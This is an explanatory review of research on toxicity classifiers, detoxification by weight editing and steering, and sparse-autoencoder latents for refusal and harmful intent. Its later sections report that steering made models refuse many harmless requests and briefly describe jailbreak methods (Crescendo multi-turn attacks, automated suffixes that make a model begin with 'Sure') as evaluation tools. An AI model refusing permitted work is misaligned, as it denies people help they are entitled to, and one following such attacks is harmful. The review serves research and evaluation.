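Text tends to get a higher toxicity score when it mentions a minority identity, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim", or is written in the African-American English dialect, though neither property is harmful. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traces both effects to the training data, drawing largely on 2019 work by Maarten Sap and colleagues.

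Identity terms can become a confound because of which comments are in the sample, since many abusive comments attack minorities. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 comments are toxic, and that the word "gay" occurs in 5% of the toxic comments and 0.5% of the others. It then occurs in 50 toxic comments and 45 harmless ones, so a comment with the word is toxic 53% of the time, compared with 10% for comments in general. A classifier that raises the score whenever the word appears will therefore make fewer errors on this data, even if every label is correct. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

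Toxicity classifiers learn to associate dialect with toxicity mainly from wrong labels. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English often misjudge it as toxic. Adding more comments in the dialect to the training data would not help if the same people rated them.

Classifiers also miss abuse. Hartmann and colleagues collect findings that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech, which readers need background knowledge to recognise. In one comparison, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and its English equivalent scored 0.97. Jigsaw hasn't documented who rated the comments or how it chose them, so outsiders can measure such gaps but can't tell what caused them.

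### Four uses of one classifier

Developers use toxicity classifiers at four points in the life of a language model:

- They score the training text and drop whatever exceeds a threshold. Google and DeepMind have reported doing this with Perspective.
- They guide generation. In plug and play language models, or PPLM, the program repeatedly shifts the model's activations in the direction that lowers the toxicity predicted by a probe.
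- They label the examples from which someone then trains another classifier or computes a toxic direction.
- They judge the result, by scoring what the finished model writes.

A classifier's errors are hard to find when the same classifier is used both to adjust a model and to evaluate it. Suppose a model writes 1,000 passages, of which 100 are abusive. The classifier flags 70 of the abusive passages and 40 harmless ones, so the measured toxicity rate is 11%. A developer then adjusts the model until the measured rate is zero. The model still writes the 30 abusive passages that the classifier missed, but it no longer writes the 40 harmless ones that were flagged. Losing those harmless passages lowers the measured rate in the same way as removing abusive ones.

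Hartmann and colleagues describe how this loop occurs in some of the field's most widely used resources. Researchers labeled toxicity datasets with Perspective, then used it to grade the models built from those labels. Filtering the training data makes the problem worse. If the filter drops much of the text in African-American English, the model learns less of the dialect, and a toxicity score doesn't measure that loss.

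Using a different classifier as the judge helps only to the extent that the two make different errors. Most of the newer work discussed below uses Detoxify, an open-source classifier, but its developers trained it on data from three Jigsaw competitions. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

### Two studies from 2021

Xu and colleagues tested how detoxification affects harmless text. They applied four methods to GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter language model from 2019. The first was PPLM, and the second was fine-tuning on non-toxic comments. The third, GeDi, uses a smaller model to adjust the probability of each next token. The fourth generates ten continuations and keeps the one with the lowest toxicity score. All four used training data from Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw published.

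They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. If perplexity doubles, the model assigns each token, on average, half the probability it did before. Perplexity is supposed to rise on toxic tweets, but a rise on harmless tweets is damage. To compare dialects, they used pairs of tweets with the same content, one in African-American English and one in what they call White-Aligned English. They also collected 1,000 harmless tweets that mention minority identities.

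PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention identities. The perplexity gap between African-American English and White-Aligned English depended on the strength of the intervention. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high with GeDi at its strongest setting.

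Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 half-tweets, 50 in each dialect, with the unmodified model's. Every method reduced toxicity, but quality fell further on African-American English, and the detoxified models tended to change the subject. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi for staying on topic only half as often on African-American English prompts as on the others.

Biased labels may not explain the whole gap. Civil Comments contains online comments rather than tweets, and if African-American English is rare in it, fine-tuning would move a model away from the dialect regardless of the labels. Fine-tuning on comments chosen without regard to toxicity would separate this effect from that of biased labels. The test may also understate the damage, because Xu and colleagues used Perspective to select the harmless tweets. This excluded harmless tweets that Perspective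 wrongly flags, which are probably the ones detoxification harms most.

In the other study, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages, and again on versions of C4 without the documents that Perspective scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. They also tried PPLM and an output filter that generates up to four continuations and stops at the first one that a separate classifier scores below 0.01.

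The toxicity measurements use RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations of an opening scored above 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective.

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all of C4 | 87% | 44% |
| Trained on the strictest selection | 41% | 17% |
| All of C4, with output filter | 31% | 5% |
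| Strictest selection, with output filter | 8% | 1% |

Welbl and colleagues filtered the training data with Perspective because it matched the evaluation most closely, so in the second row the same classifier both filters the data and scores the results. The output filter uses a different model, but they trained that one on Civil Comments, too.

People rated 300 continuations for each setting, with at least three ratings per text. Their average toxicity ratings fell roughly as Perspective's scores did, which confirmed that detoxification works. But when a text from a strongly detoxified model still got a high score from Perspective, the raters often disagreed that it was toxic.

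The example with 1,000 passages shows why this is likely to happen. The classifier had flagged 110 passages, of which 70 (64%) were abusive. If an intervention removes 63 of those 70 but only 20 of the 40 harmless ones, the classifier still flags 27 passages, of which only 7 (26%) are abusive. The better the intervention works, the larger the share of false alarms among the remaining high scores, so a developer who keeps lowering the score is then mostly removing harmless text.

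Detoxification also raised the model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on ordinary text, and raised it more on text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. Welbl and colleagues add that a model can do well on likelihood measures like this one and still treat groups unequally in the text it generates.

Both studies tested models much smaller than current ones, so the amount of damage may be different in larger models. Their design is still useful because they measured the kind of harmless text that classifiers tend to misjudge, which most later work on toxic directions has not done.

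### Layer-wise projection

*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProFS, which removes several toxic directions from a model's weights. ProFS needs pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. The non-toxic halves come from Wikipedia, and PPLM generated the toxic halves, so a toxicity classifier had already determined what counts as toxic. Each pair also contrasts encyclopaedic prose with language model output.

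For each layer, the method works as follows:

1. Subtract the activations of each non-toxic text from those of its toxic counterpart, and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix T.
2. Compute the average activation μ of the non-toxic texts and project it out of every row.
3. Take the directions along which the rows are largest, using singular value decomposition, a relative of principal component analysis. Uppaal and colleagues keep two directions for GPT-2 and ten for larger models.
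4. Project these directions out of the weights that write the layer's output, so that the layer can no longer write anything along them.

To interpret a direction, they list the tokens it makes most likely. In GPT-2, the average μ corresponds to commas and words like "the". The strongest toxic direction corresponds to obscenities, and the second to a mixture that includes "damn", "stupid", "really" and "kinda". "Really" and "kinda" are informal but not abusive, as one would expect if the second direction also captures the difference between conversation and an encyclopaedia. The third and fourth directions concern topics such as nations and globalisation, and the edit to GPT-2 does not change them.

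With 500 pairs, the edit lowered GPT-2's average Detoxify score from 0.48 to 0.27 and raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 29.7 to 32.5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one text of each pair, lowered the Detoxify score to 0.36 with 2,000 pairs.

Skipping the second step removes the average μ along with the other directions. The toxicity score then fell to 0.10, much lower than with the full method, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model produced strings of meaningless characters. Detoxify gives low scores to nonsense, so a low score can also mean that the model is broken.

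Uppaal and colleagues present resistance to labelling errors as an advantage. When they swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels in half of the pairs, the result hardly changed. The reason is that each chosen direction v maximises

Σ (tᵢ · v)²

where tᵢ is the difference for pair i. A swap reverses the sign of tᵢ and leaves its square as it was. A difference of means would shrink to almost nothing if half the pairs were reversed.

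This protects only against accidental swaps. The method finds what differs most between the two halves of the pairs, and it would find the same directions if every label were reversed. If the toxic halves are consistently more informal, or if harmless dialect is labeled toxic throughout the data, the squares include these properties along with real abuse.

### Why removing single vectors did little

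Every layer in these models contains a feed-forward network, which adds up many fixed vectors with coefficients that depend on the input. Earlier work treated the vectors most similar to a toxicity probe as the place where toxicity is stored. *GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) and *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by suppressing those vectors. Removing the 500 most toxic ones lowered the average toxicity score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model.

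They attribute this to other vectors, which can still combine to produce the toxic direction. Suppose the toxic direction is (1, 0) and the vector pointing exactly along it has been deleted. If the network still contains (0.5, 0.9) and (0.5, −0.9), their sum is (1, 0). A vector that looks harmless, such as (−1, 0), also produces (1, 0) when its coefficient is −1. Duan and colleagues found vectors like this that promote ordinary tokens when their coefficient is positive and obscenities when it is negative. Such vectors matter less in GPT-2, where coefficients can barely fall below zero, than in Qwen3, where they can take either sign.

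A simpler possible cause of the small effect is that much of the toxicity never depended on the 500 deleted vectors. GPT-2 medium contains about 98,000 of these vectors, so the deleted ones are roughly half a percent. With either cause, the remedy is projection, which stops the whole network from writing along the toxic direction.

### One subspace for all layers

Duan and colleagues also object to ProFS's separate directions for each layer. In the lowest and highest layers, the strongest direction corresponds to ordinary words or punctuation, so projecting it out removes something other than toxicity. Their method collects candidate directions from every layer in the same way as ProFS and then ranks them. For each candidate it takes the tokens that the direction makes most likely and computes

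toxicity score = (number of these tokens on a list of bad words) / (number of tokens taken)

It keeps the candidates that score well above average, reduces them to a few principal components, and projects these components out of a chosen layer and every layer above it. The 2026 version applies the same procedure to newer models.

In this ranking, a direction counts as toxic if it promotes words on the list, which makes the proxy explicit. A direction for contempt expressed in polite words would score zero, and the method would discard it. Duan and colleagues note that another signal, such as indicators of implicit bias, could replace the list, but their experiments use the list.

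The resulting subspace includes more than abuse. In the 2025 version, one of the two most toxic directions in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, corresponds to "males", "Females" and "Sex", and the other includes "album" and "albums" among its obscenities. Words for men and women are common in pornographic and misogynist text, so this looks like the sampling problem again. Token lists are only a rough guide to what a direction does, however. (For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the 2026 paper prints the lists that the 2025 paper gave for two other models, word for word, so these are probably a copying error.)

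The evidence that layers share a toxic direction is mixed. Directions from neighbouring middle layers were nearly identical, with cosines close to 1. Duan and colleagues also added 100 times a middle-layer direction to activations in the first and last layers, which made obscenities the most likely tokens. But they used the same matrix to translate every layer's activations into tokens, so a large enough multiple of the direction will dominate the result at any layer, whether or not the layer normally uses it.

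### Random subspaces and early layers

Duan and colleagues tested whether the choice of subspace matters by projecting out random subspaces of the same size, orthogonal to the toxic one. The table gives results from 2026, with perplexity measured on Wikipedia text.

| Edit | Qwen3-8B: toxicity | Qwen3-8B: perplexity | Llama-3.1-8B: toxicity | Llama-3.1-8B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 10.60 | 0.427 | 9.71 |
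| Toxic subspace | 0.253 | 11.38 | 0.245 | 11.16 |
| Toxic subspace without ranking | 0.298 | 15.24 | 0.305 | 12.47 |
| Random subspace | 0.462 | 13.83 | 0.413 | 12.57 |

Removing a random subspace left toxicity almost unchanged, so the reduction does not come just from disturbing the model. The 2025 experiments had the same outcome. But this control can't show that the subspace represents harm, because removing a subspace that contained only obscene vocabulary would also lower the Detoxify score.

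The random subspaces raised perplexity on Wikipedia articles more than the toxic one did, which Duan and colleagues take as a sign that their method is precise. But these articles contain few obscenities and little informal speech, so an edit that made a model worse at conversational English or a dialect might barely affect perplexity on them. Xu and colleagues would have missed most of the damage they found in GPT-2 if they had tested it only on Wikipedia.

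Projection also damages the model much more in the early layers. When Duan and colleagues projected the toxic subspace out of every layer of Mistral-7B from the second upwards, perplexity rose from 7.5 to 231.7. When they started at the third layer, it rose only to 9.7. Those directions evidently serve some basic function in the second layer. Uppaal and colleagues start projecting around the middle of the model for the same reason.

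Some sample outputs in the 2026 paper show that the toxicity score can fall even when the insult stays the same. One prompt begins "Get your head out of your", and the original Qwen3-14B completes it with "ass", for a score of 0.855. The edited model completes it with "posterior", for a score of 0.011.

Another prompt is the start of a news report in which a woman describes what a man did with his hand. Most of the original models continue with a sexual assault, and Detoxify scores their continuations at 0.88 or more. After the edit, the man typically reaches into her bag or takes her phone. A report of an assault is not abuse, and a model that turns it into a theft can no longer repeat what a victim said, yet Detoxify scores the change as an improvement.

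### A subspace from gradients

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, criticise earlier methods for tying toxicity to single words, when it often depends on the whole passage. They use the model to generate continuations of 2,000 prompts, then score each full continuation with a classifier. They then mask one token at a time and label a token toxic if masking it lowers the score by more than a fixed amount.

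For each toxic token, the method computes the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to the final activation h, which gives the change to h that would make the token more likely. It then stacks the gradients, extracts their main directions with singular value decomposition, and subtracts part of the activation's component along those directions while the model runs.

The gradient has a simple form if the output layer is linear, as Singh and colleagues assume in their theoretical analysis. The model then has an output vector w for every token, and the probability of token y is proportional to exp(w_y · h). Differentiating the logarithm gives

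gradient = w_y − Σ pⱼ wⱼ

which is the output vector of the toxic token minus the probability-weighted average of all output vectors. The subspace therefore consists mainly of the output vectors of toxic words, and removing it makes those words less likely. Scoring whole passages affects which words enter the subspace, but the intervention still acts on words. If an abusive passage contains no single word whose removal lowers the score enough, it contributes nothing.

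In Mistral-7B, subtracting half the component lowered average toxicity from 0.50 to 0.31, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.7 to 9.2. Intervening only when a classifier predicted toxicity lowered toxicity further, to 0.29, and raised perplexity less, to 8.6. In GPT-2 the method had almost no effect. Singh and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity for this kind of control, but in their own comparison ProFS lowered GPT-2's toxicity from 0.54 to 0.24, so the final-layer subspace they used may just fit GPT-2 badly.

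One of their examples resembles the one with "posterior". The model originally continued the prompt "So, I'm starting to think she's full" with an obscenity, for a toxicity score of 0.93. After the intervention, it continued with "of it", and the score fell to 0.0006. The two phrases mean the same thing in colloquial English.

### What these evaluations covered

A method that removes obscene words but leaves contempt in place would score well on most of these evaluations. To rule this out, evaluators need to test the method on abusive text that contains no obscenities. They also need to test it on harmless text that mentions minorities or uses their dialects, to see whether it removes too much.

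*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the first test. It steers attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, chosen by an estimate of how far each one is both necessary and sufficient for toxicity. The prompts include implicit hate speech and ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about minority groups. A language model wrote a non-toxic paraphrase of every toxic sentence, so most of the topic should cancel out of the steering direction.

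On implicit hate, the average score for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 0.30 to 0.21. Detoxify again produced the scores, and it may not recognise implicit hate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that automated classifiers can miss subtle toxicity and that subtler harm might persist. Two people also rated a sample of 60 outputs, and average toxicity fell from 0.240 to 0.184. If each version of the model contributed 60 outputs, the difference amounts to three or four outputs. The published ratings combine all three datasets, so they can't show whether implicit hate declined.

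| Work | Source of the toxic label | Main judge | Implicit abuse | Harmless identity terms or dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppaal and colleagues | Text generated with PPLM | Detoxify | Not tested | Not tested |
| Duan and colleagues, 2025 and 2026 | Toxic and non-toxic pairs, list of bad words | Detoxify | Not tested | Not tested |
| Singh and colleagues | A toxicity classifier | Detoxify | Not tested | Not tested |
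| Wang and colleagues | Datasets of toxic text and their paraphrases | Detoxify | Tested | Not tested |

The table covers the main experiments. None of the four measured what Xu and Welbl and their colleagues measured in 2021, although the paired tweets in two dialects already existed. The methods may do less damage than detoxification did then, since they remove only a few directions, but that is a guess. The same gap affects the nonlinear erasure that Simai and colleagues tested on toxic prompts, because those labels also came from an automatic score.

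### The end of Perspective API

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will remain in service until 31 December 2026. The company cites lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason for ending the service, and it offers no help with moving to another tool.

Researchers had trouble comparing results even while the service was running, because Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without giving each version a number that they could cite. Hartmann and colleagues report that when another team rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark also changed. A developer who scored a model before the update and its detoxified version afterwards could have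 credited the detoxification method with an improvement that came from the change in the classifier.

After Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to repeat the old measurements. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will remain available for historical comparison. The archive won't include scores for text that models write in future, so new methods will need another way to score toxicity.

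Hartmann and colleagues find no existing classifier that has both a stable version and a clearly stated definition of what it measures. Detoxify is open but inherits Jigsaw's definition. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the service's name, as happened with Perspective. Classifiers such as Llama Guard take the definition from a written policy, so the definition is visible, but whoever writes the policy decides it. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise open classifiers with fixed versions and calibrated scores.

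They admit that their criticism may be harsher on Perspective than on its competitors because Jigsaw published more about its system, including its failures. They mainly object to a whole field depending on one company's classifier, and that objection would apply to a better classifier too. Models trained on text that Perspective filtered will stay in use after December, as will classifiers and directions that researchers derived from its labels. If one of these gives a result that differs from human judgement on new text, nobody will be able to check whether Perspective would have made the same error.

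## Sparse-autoencoder latents as stand-ins for concepts

Differences of means, probes and toxic subspaces all start from labels and inherit any mistakes in them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which splits activations into many latents, is trained without labels. Someone then inspects a latent and concludes that it stands for refusal or violence. This keeps the confounds of a labelled dataset out of the direction, but the latent's name may still be wrong, and the training objective can leave odd gaps in what the latent covers.

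### How an SAE encodes and rebuilds an activation

The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list f, which holds one number for each latent. The decoder turns f into an estimate x̂ of the original activation:

- f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
- x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero (in some designs, everything below a learned threshold), so a latent is either off or active with a positive value. Each latent's column in W_dec is a direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its value and adds up the results.

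Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which grows with the total activity of the latents. Some SAEs penalise the number of active latents instead, and others keep the k most active latents and set the rest to zero. O'Brien and colleagues used the last design for Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. Their SAE has 24,576 latents, of which at most 32 can be active on any token.

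A given text involves only a few of the concepts a model represents, so researchers hope that an SAE forced to rebuild each activation from a handful of directions will learn directions that match those concepts. The formula doesn't guarantee this. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, call sparsity a proxy for interpretability and trace several typical SAE failures to it.

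To label a latent, a researcher collects the texts on which it is most active and describes what they have in common, or asks a language model to do so. Because this leaves out texts on which the latent is inactive, a label can fit every collected text and still cover far more than the latent detects.

A latent also has two directions. Its encoder row determines when it is active, and its decoder column determines what it adds to the activation. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, connect this to Haufe and colleagues' distinction between a filter and a pattern, and take the decoder direction as the representation of the concept.

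O'Brien and colleagues steer by clamping. They replace the value fᵢ of one latent with a constant c on every token, run the decoder, and add back whatever part of x the SAE had failed to rebuild. If wᵢ is the latent's decoder direction, the result simplifies to

x + (c − fᵢ)wᵢ

Clamping is therefore ordinary steering along wᵢ, except that tokens on which the latent was already active move less.

### Being active and having an effect

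"Refusal latent" can mean a latent that is active when the model refuses or one where increasing its activation makes the model refuse, and a latent can have either property without the other.

O'Brien and colleagues asked Phi-3 Mini how to make a Molotov cocktail and found 52 latents that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped these latents to 12, one at a time, and ran the model on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests, many of them framed as role play or hypothetical scenarios. The unsteered model refused about 58% of the unsafe prompts. Only 13 of the 52 latents raised that rate when clamped, some by less than a percentage point.

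One of the other 39 latents is an example of the reverse. It seems to be about something other than refusal, but clamping it had a large effect on refusal. O'Brien and colleagues call it a philosophy latent, based on the model's output when they turned it up. Clamping it lowered refusals of unsafe prompts to 34% and raised refusals of safe ones from 6% to 30%.

### Splitting and absorption

Latents also tend to stay inactive in some cases where their concept is present, and these failures are systematic. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this with an indisputable concept, the first letter of a word, using SAEs that Google DeepMind had published for Gemma-2-2B. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and then looked for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

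Chanin and colleagues sometimes found two latents for one concept. In one SAE, "starts with L" corresponds to a latent for lowercase l and another for capital L. They consider this feature splitting fairly harmless because both latents are easy to find. Splitting would matter more for harm. Martin-Linares and Ling describe how a latent for punctuation can split into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. If harm splits in the same way, there may be a latent for weapons and another for fraud but none for harm in general, and an operator who watches only the weapons latent will miss fraud.

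Absorption is harder to notice. One latent looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its activations that are on S words) and recall (the share of S words that activate it), is 0.81 out of 1. But it doesn't activate on "short", which the model can spell and the probe classifies correctly. Another latent, for "short" and variants such as "SHORT", activates instead.

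The direction of the "short" latent has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the S latent's. But on "short" its value is about five times as high, so it adds roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as the S latent normally would. To check that the model uses this, Chanin and colleagues set the latent to zero and measured how strongly the model still preferred S to other letters. The preference dropped far more than when they zeroed any other latent. When they projected the probe direction out of the "short" latent and repeated the test, the effect almost vanished, which showed that the word-specific latent had absorbed the general feature.

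Absorption appeared in every one of the hundreds of SAEs tested, and was more common in larger and sparser ones. Sparse SAEs tend to have first-letter latents with high precision and low recall, and denser SAEs the opposite, so changing the sparsity only trades one error for another. None of the SAEs matched the probe. The true rate of absorption is probably higher than the measured one, because the count includes only cases where the main latent is completely off and a single other latent clearly dominates.

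### Why the penalty rewards gaps

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the penalty whenever one feature occurs only together with another. To illustrate their proof, suppose that a model represents harm along a unit vector h and ransomware, software that locks files for extortion, along an orthogonal unit vector r. Every request to write ransomware is harmful, so its activation is h + r, while any other harmful request has activation h.

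| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder direction of the harm latent | h | h − r |
| Decoder direction of the harm latent | h | h |
| Encoder direction of the ransomware latent | r | r |
| Decoder direction of the ransomware latent | r | r + h |
| Latents active on a ransomware request | both | ransomware only |

With absorption, the harm latent's value on a ransomware request is 1 − 1 = 0. The ransomware latent has the value 1 and adds r + h, so the SAE still rebuilds the activation perfectly. Suppose 10% of all requests are harmful and 2% ask for ransomware. Without absorption, the latents' total activity averages 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.12 per request. With absorption, it averages 0.10, so training that minimises error plus activity will push the SAE towards absorption.

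The harm latent is now off for a fifth of all harmful requests, the ones for ransomware, so it can't detect them. Its most active examples are all harmful, so someone labeling it from those examples would not notice the gap. Setting it to zero doesn't remove the harm from ransomware requests either, because the latent was already at zero and the harm enters through the ransomware latent. Amplifying the harm latent still largely works in this example despite the absorption, because its decoder direction is still exactly h.

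Few topics are always harmful. Chanin and colleagues also trained a small SAE on artificial data in which the specific feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time and alone the rest of the time. Absorption was only partial. When both features were present, the general latent was active at 0.67 instead of 1, and the specific latent still took on part of the general direction. A latent for explosives might likewise include a little of the harm direction, and turning it up would then push a mining engineer's question towards "harmful". Nobody in these studies measured absorption for harm itself, so we don't know how large the gaps are in practice.

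Matryoshka SAEs are a partial remedy. They contain nested dictionaries of increasing size, and each is trained to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. When a general latent in the smallest dictionary misses a case, a specific latent found only in the larger ones can't fill the gap in the smallest dictionary's reconstruction. According to Martin-Linares and Ling, this substantially reduces absorption and splitting, but latents still vary from one training run to the next. The harm latent of one SAE may have no counterpart in another trained on the same model.

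### Latents and probes for harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well SAE latents and ordinary linear probes detect harmful intent in prompts to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model. They counted a prompt as harmful even if a jailbreak got the model to answer it, so the labels reflected harm rather than refusal.

Smith and colleagues deliberately made the task hard. They wrapped some harmful prompts in jailbreaks and made others innocuous without changing the text, for instance by asking how many words it contained. The test set used datasets, jailbreaks and innocuous tasks that had not appeared in training. They expected this to favour SAEs, since a detector built from a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental features of the data.

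| Detector | Training data | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Single best latent | Poor fit | Much worse than the probe |
| About 20 latents | Good fit | Distinctly worse than the probe |

Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations also did worse on the new data than a probe on the original activations, so some of the information about harm was in the part the SAE failed to reconstruct.

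The SAE did help in one way: Smith and colleagues noticed from its latents that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and removed these differences before the comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to detect brackets instead of harmfulness. They suspect that they would have found the problem without an SAE, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* supports this by showing that simple methods can reveal spurious correlations about as well. In the same study, SAE-based probes sometimes beat ordinary probes on individual datasets, but adding them to a pool of ordinary probes brought no consistent gain, even with scarce or noisy data. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same team warns that a lower reconstruction error may be weak evidence that an SAE is useful.

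Smith and colleagues' linear probe was nearly perfect, while in the experiments of Mishra and colleagues, detectors applied at the end of the request did worse than word counts. The data probably explain much of this difference, since Smith and colleagues trained their probe on jailbroken prompts and tested it on other jailbreaks of broadly similar kinds. Their result shows that a supervised probe can use information that single latents miss, but not that the probe would work against every disguise.

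Smith and colleagues leave open why no single latent was enough. The model may represent harmful intent as many related concepts, which the probe adds up, or the SAE may have failed to learn a single concept that the model does represent.

A third possible explanation is geometric. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, treat a latent as the set of inputs on which it is active. For the standard kind of SAE, that set is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a model represents the dose in a medical question along one axis, and advice is dangerous when the dose is far too low or far too high. No flat boundary can put both ends of the axis on one side and the middle on the other, so no single latent can stand for "dangerous dose", however well the SAE is trained. Requiring several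 latents to be active at once doesn't help, because if their overlap includes both ends, it also includes the middle. An alarm would need one latent for each end and would have to go off when either is active.

Zhang and colleagues also distinguish between asking which units respond to a concept and asking what a given unit responds to. In their example, pictures of tigers activate three units, one of which is also active on cars. Someone who starts from the concept "tiger" will find that unit and may be satisfied with it, while someone who starts from the unit will describe it as "tiger or car". Whether the unit counts as mixing concepts depends on which concepts people have words for. They cite an argument by Nick Cammarata, also from 2026, that individual neurons which seem to mix unrelated concepts often detect one coherent pattern. If Cammarata is right, more units stand for a single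 concept than researchers used to think, but that concept need not match "harm" or any other word people have.

### Turning up one refusal latent

O'Brien and colleagues searched through 52 latents, chose the one that raised refusals of unsafe prompts most, and tested it in detail. The table compares two clamp values with a written instruction at the start of the conversation that told the model to be responsible. Crescendo is an attack in which another model leads the conversation towards a harmful request over several turns. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

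| | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts | 58.33% | 90.65% | 96.02% | 69.50% |
| Refusals of safe WildGuard prompts | 6.03% | 40.63% | 68.36% | 18.10% |
| Refusals of safe XSTest prompts | 21.60% | 36.40% | 45.60% | 55.20% |
| Success of Crescendo attacks | 55.92% | 42.74% | 32.58% | 29.36% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.80% | 58.62% | 35.98% | 68.00% |
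| GSM8K accuracy | 82.50% | 69.98% | 35.56% | 83.50% |

A clamp of 10, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as the balanced setting, raised refusals by 35 percentage points on safe WildGuard prompts and by 32 on unsafe ones. Raising the clamp to 12 added another 28 points on safe prompts and 5 on unsafe ones. If 50 of 1,000 requests were unsafe, a clamp of 12 would, at these rates, prevent about 19 harmful answers and cause about 590 needless refusals. Ordinary traffic would probably see fewer needless refusals, because many of WildGuard's safe prompts resemble attacks.

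On WildGuard, the runner-up in the search was more selective than the latent with the strongest effect. Also clamped to 12, it raised refusals of unsafe prompts to 79% and of safe ones to only 19%, which widened the gap between the two from 52 to 60 points. But on XSTest the gap narrowed from 69 to 60, so this isn't firm evidence that the runner-up follows harm more closely.

Gentler steering worked well against attacks that append a string of characters, found by automated search, to make the model start its reply with "Sure". Clamping both latents to 4 cut the success rate of these attacks from 54% to 13%, and MMLU fell by only 3 points. But O'Brien and colleagues computed the strings on the unsteered model. They did not test whether an attacker who knew about the clamp could succeed by running the search on the steered model.

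They also tried steering only when a separate classifier judged the prompt unsafe. Refusals of unsafe prompts then rose by 28 points instead of 38, because the classifier missed some of those prompts, but much of the damage to harmless prompts disappeared. The same classifier also decided which replies counted as refusals, so its judgments of prompts and replies aren't independent.

### How much of the damage is proxy mismatch

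The clamp made the model refuse harmless requests and do worse at exams and arithmetic. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers, so refusals don't explain the lower scores. On MMLU, the model picked option C far too often.

To test whether the lower scores were related to refusal, O'Brien and colleagues turned up the philosophy latent instead. Accuracy fell again, in some cases further than with the refusal latent, and the model brought up philosophy where it was irrelevant. It also credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. They conclude that the losses reflect a general limitation of steering with latents rather than a trade-off between safety and ability.

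That seems right for the benchmark scores. Their SAE gives every decoder direction a length of 1, so clamping either latent to the same value moves a token's activation by the same distance if the latent was off. Results from a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, point the same way. Raising the clamp on one refusal latent from 2.5 to 3 cut GSM8K accuracy from 61% to 7%, but refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose only from 8% to 9.6%, so a growing tendency to refuse did not cause the drop in accuracy.

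The control doesn't separate the effect of the intervention's strength from the effect of overlap with useful directions. Philosophy is a subject on MMLU, and a philosophy latent may share directions with much else the model represents. A random direction, scaled to disturb neutral text equally, would have been a better test of strength alone.

Over-refusal, however, depended heavily on the choice of latent. At the same clamp of 12, the model refused less than 15% of safe prompts with most of the 52 latents, but 65% with the chosen one. So disturbing the model doesn't fully explain the over-refusal. Still, even a perfect harm latent might have had a similar effect, since clamping, like plain steering, shifts harmless requests too.

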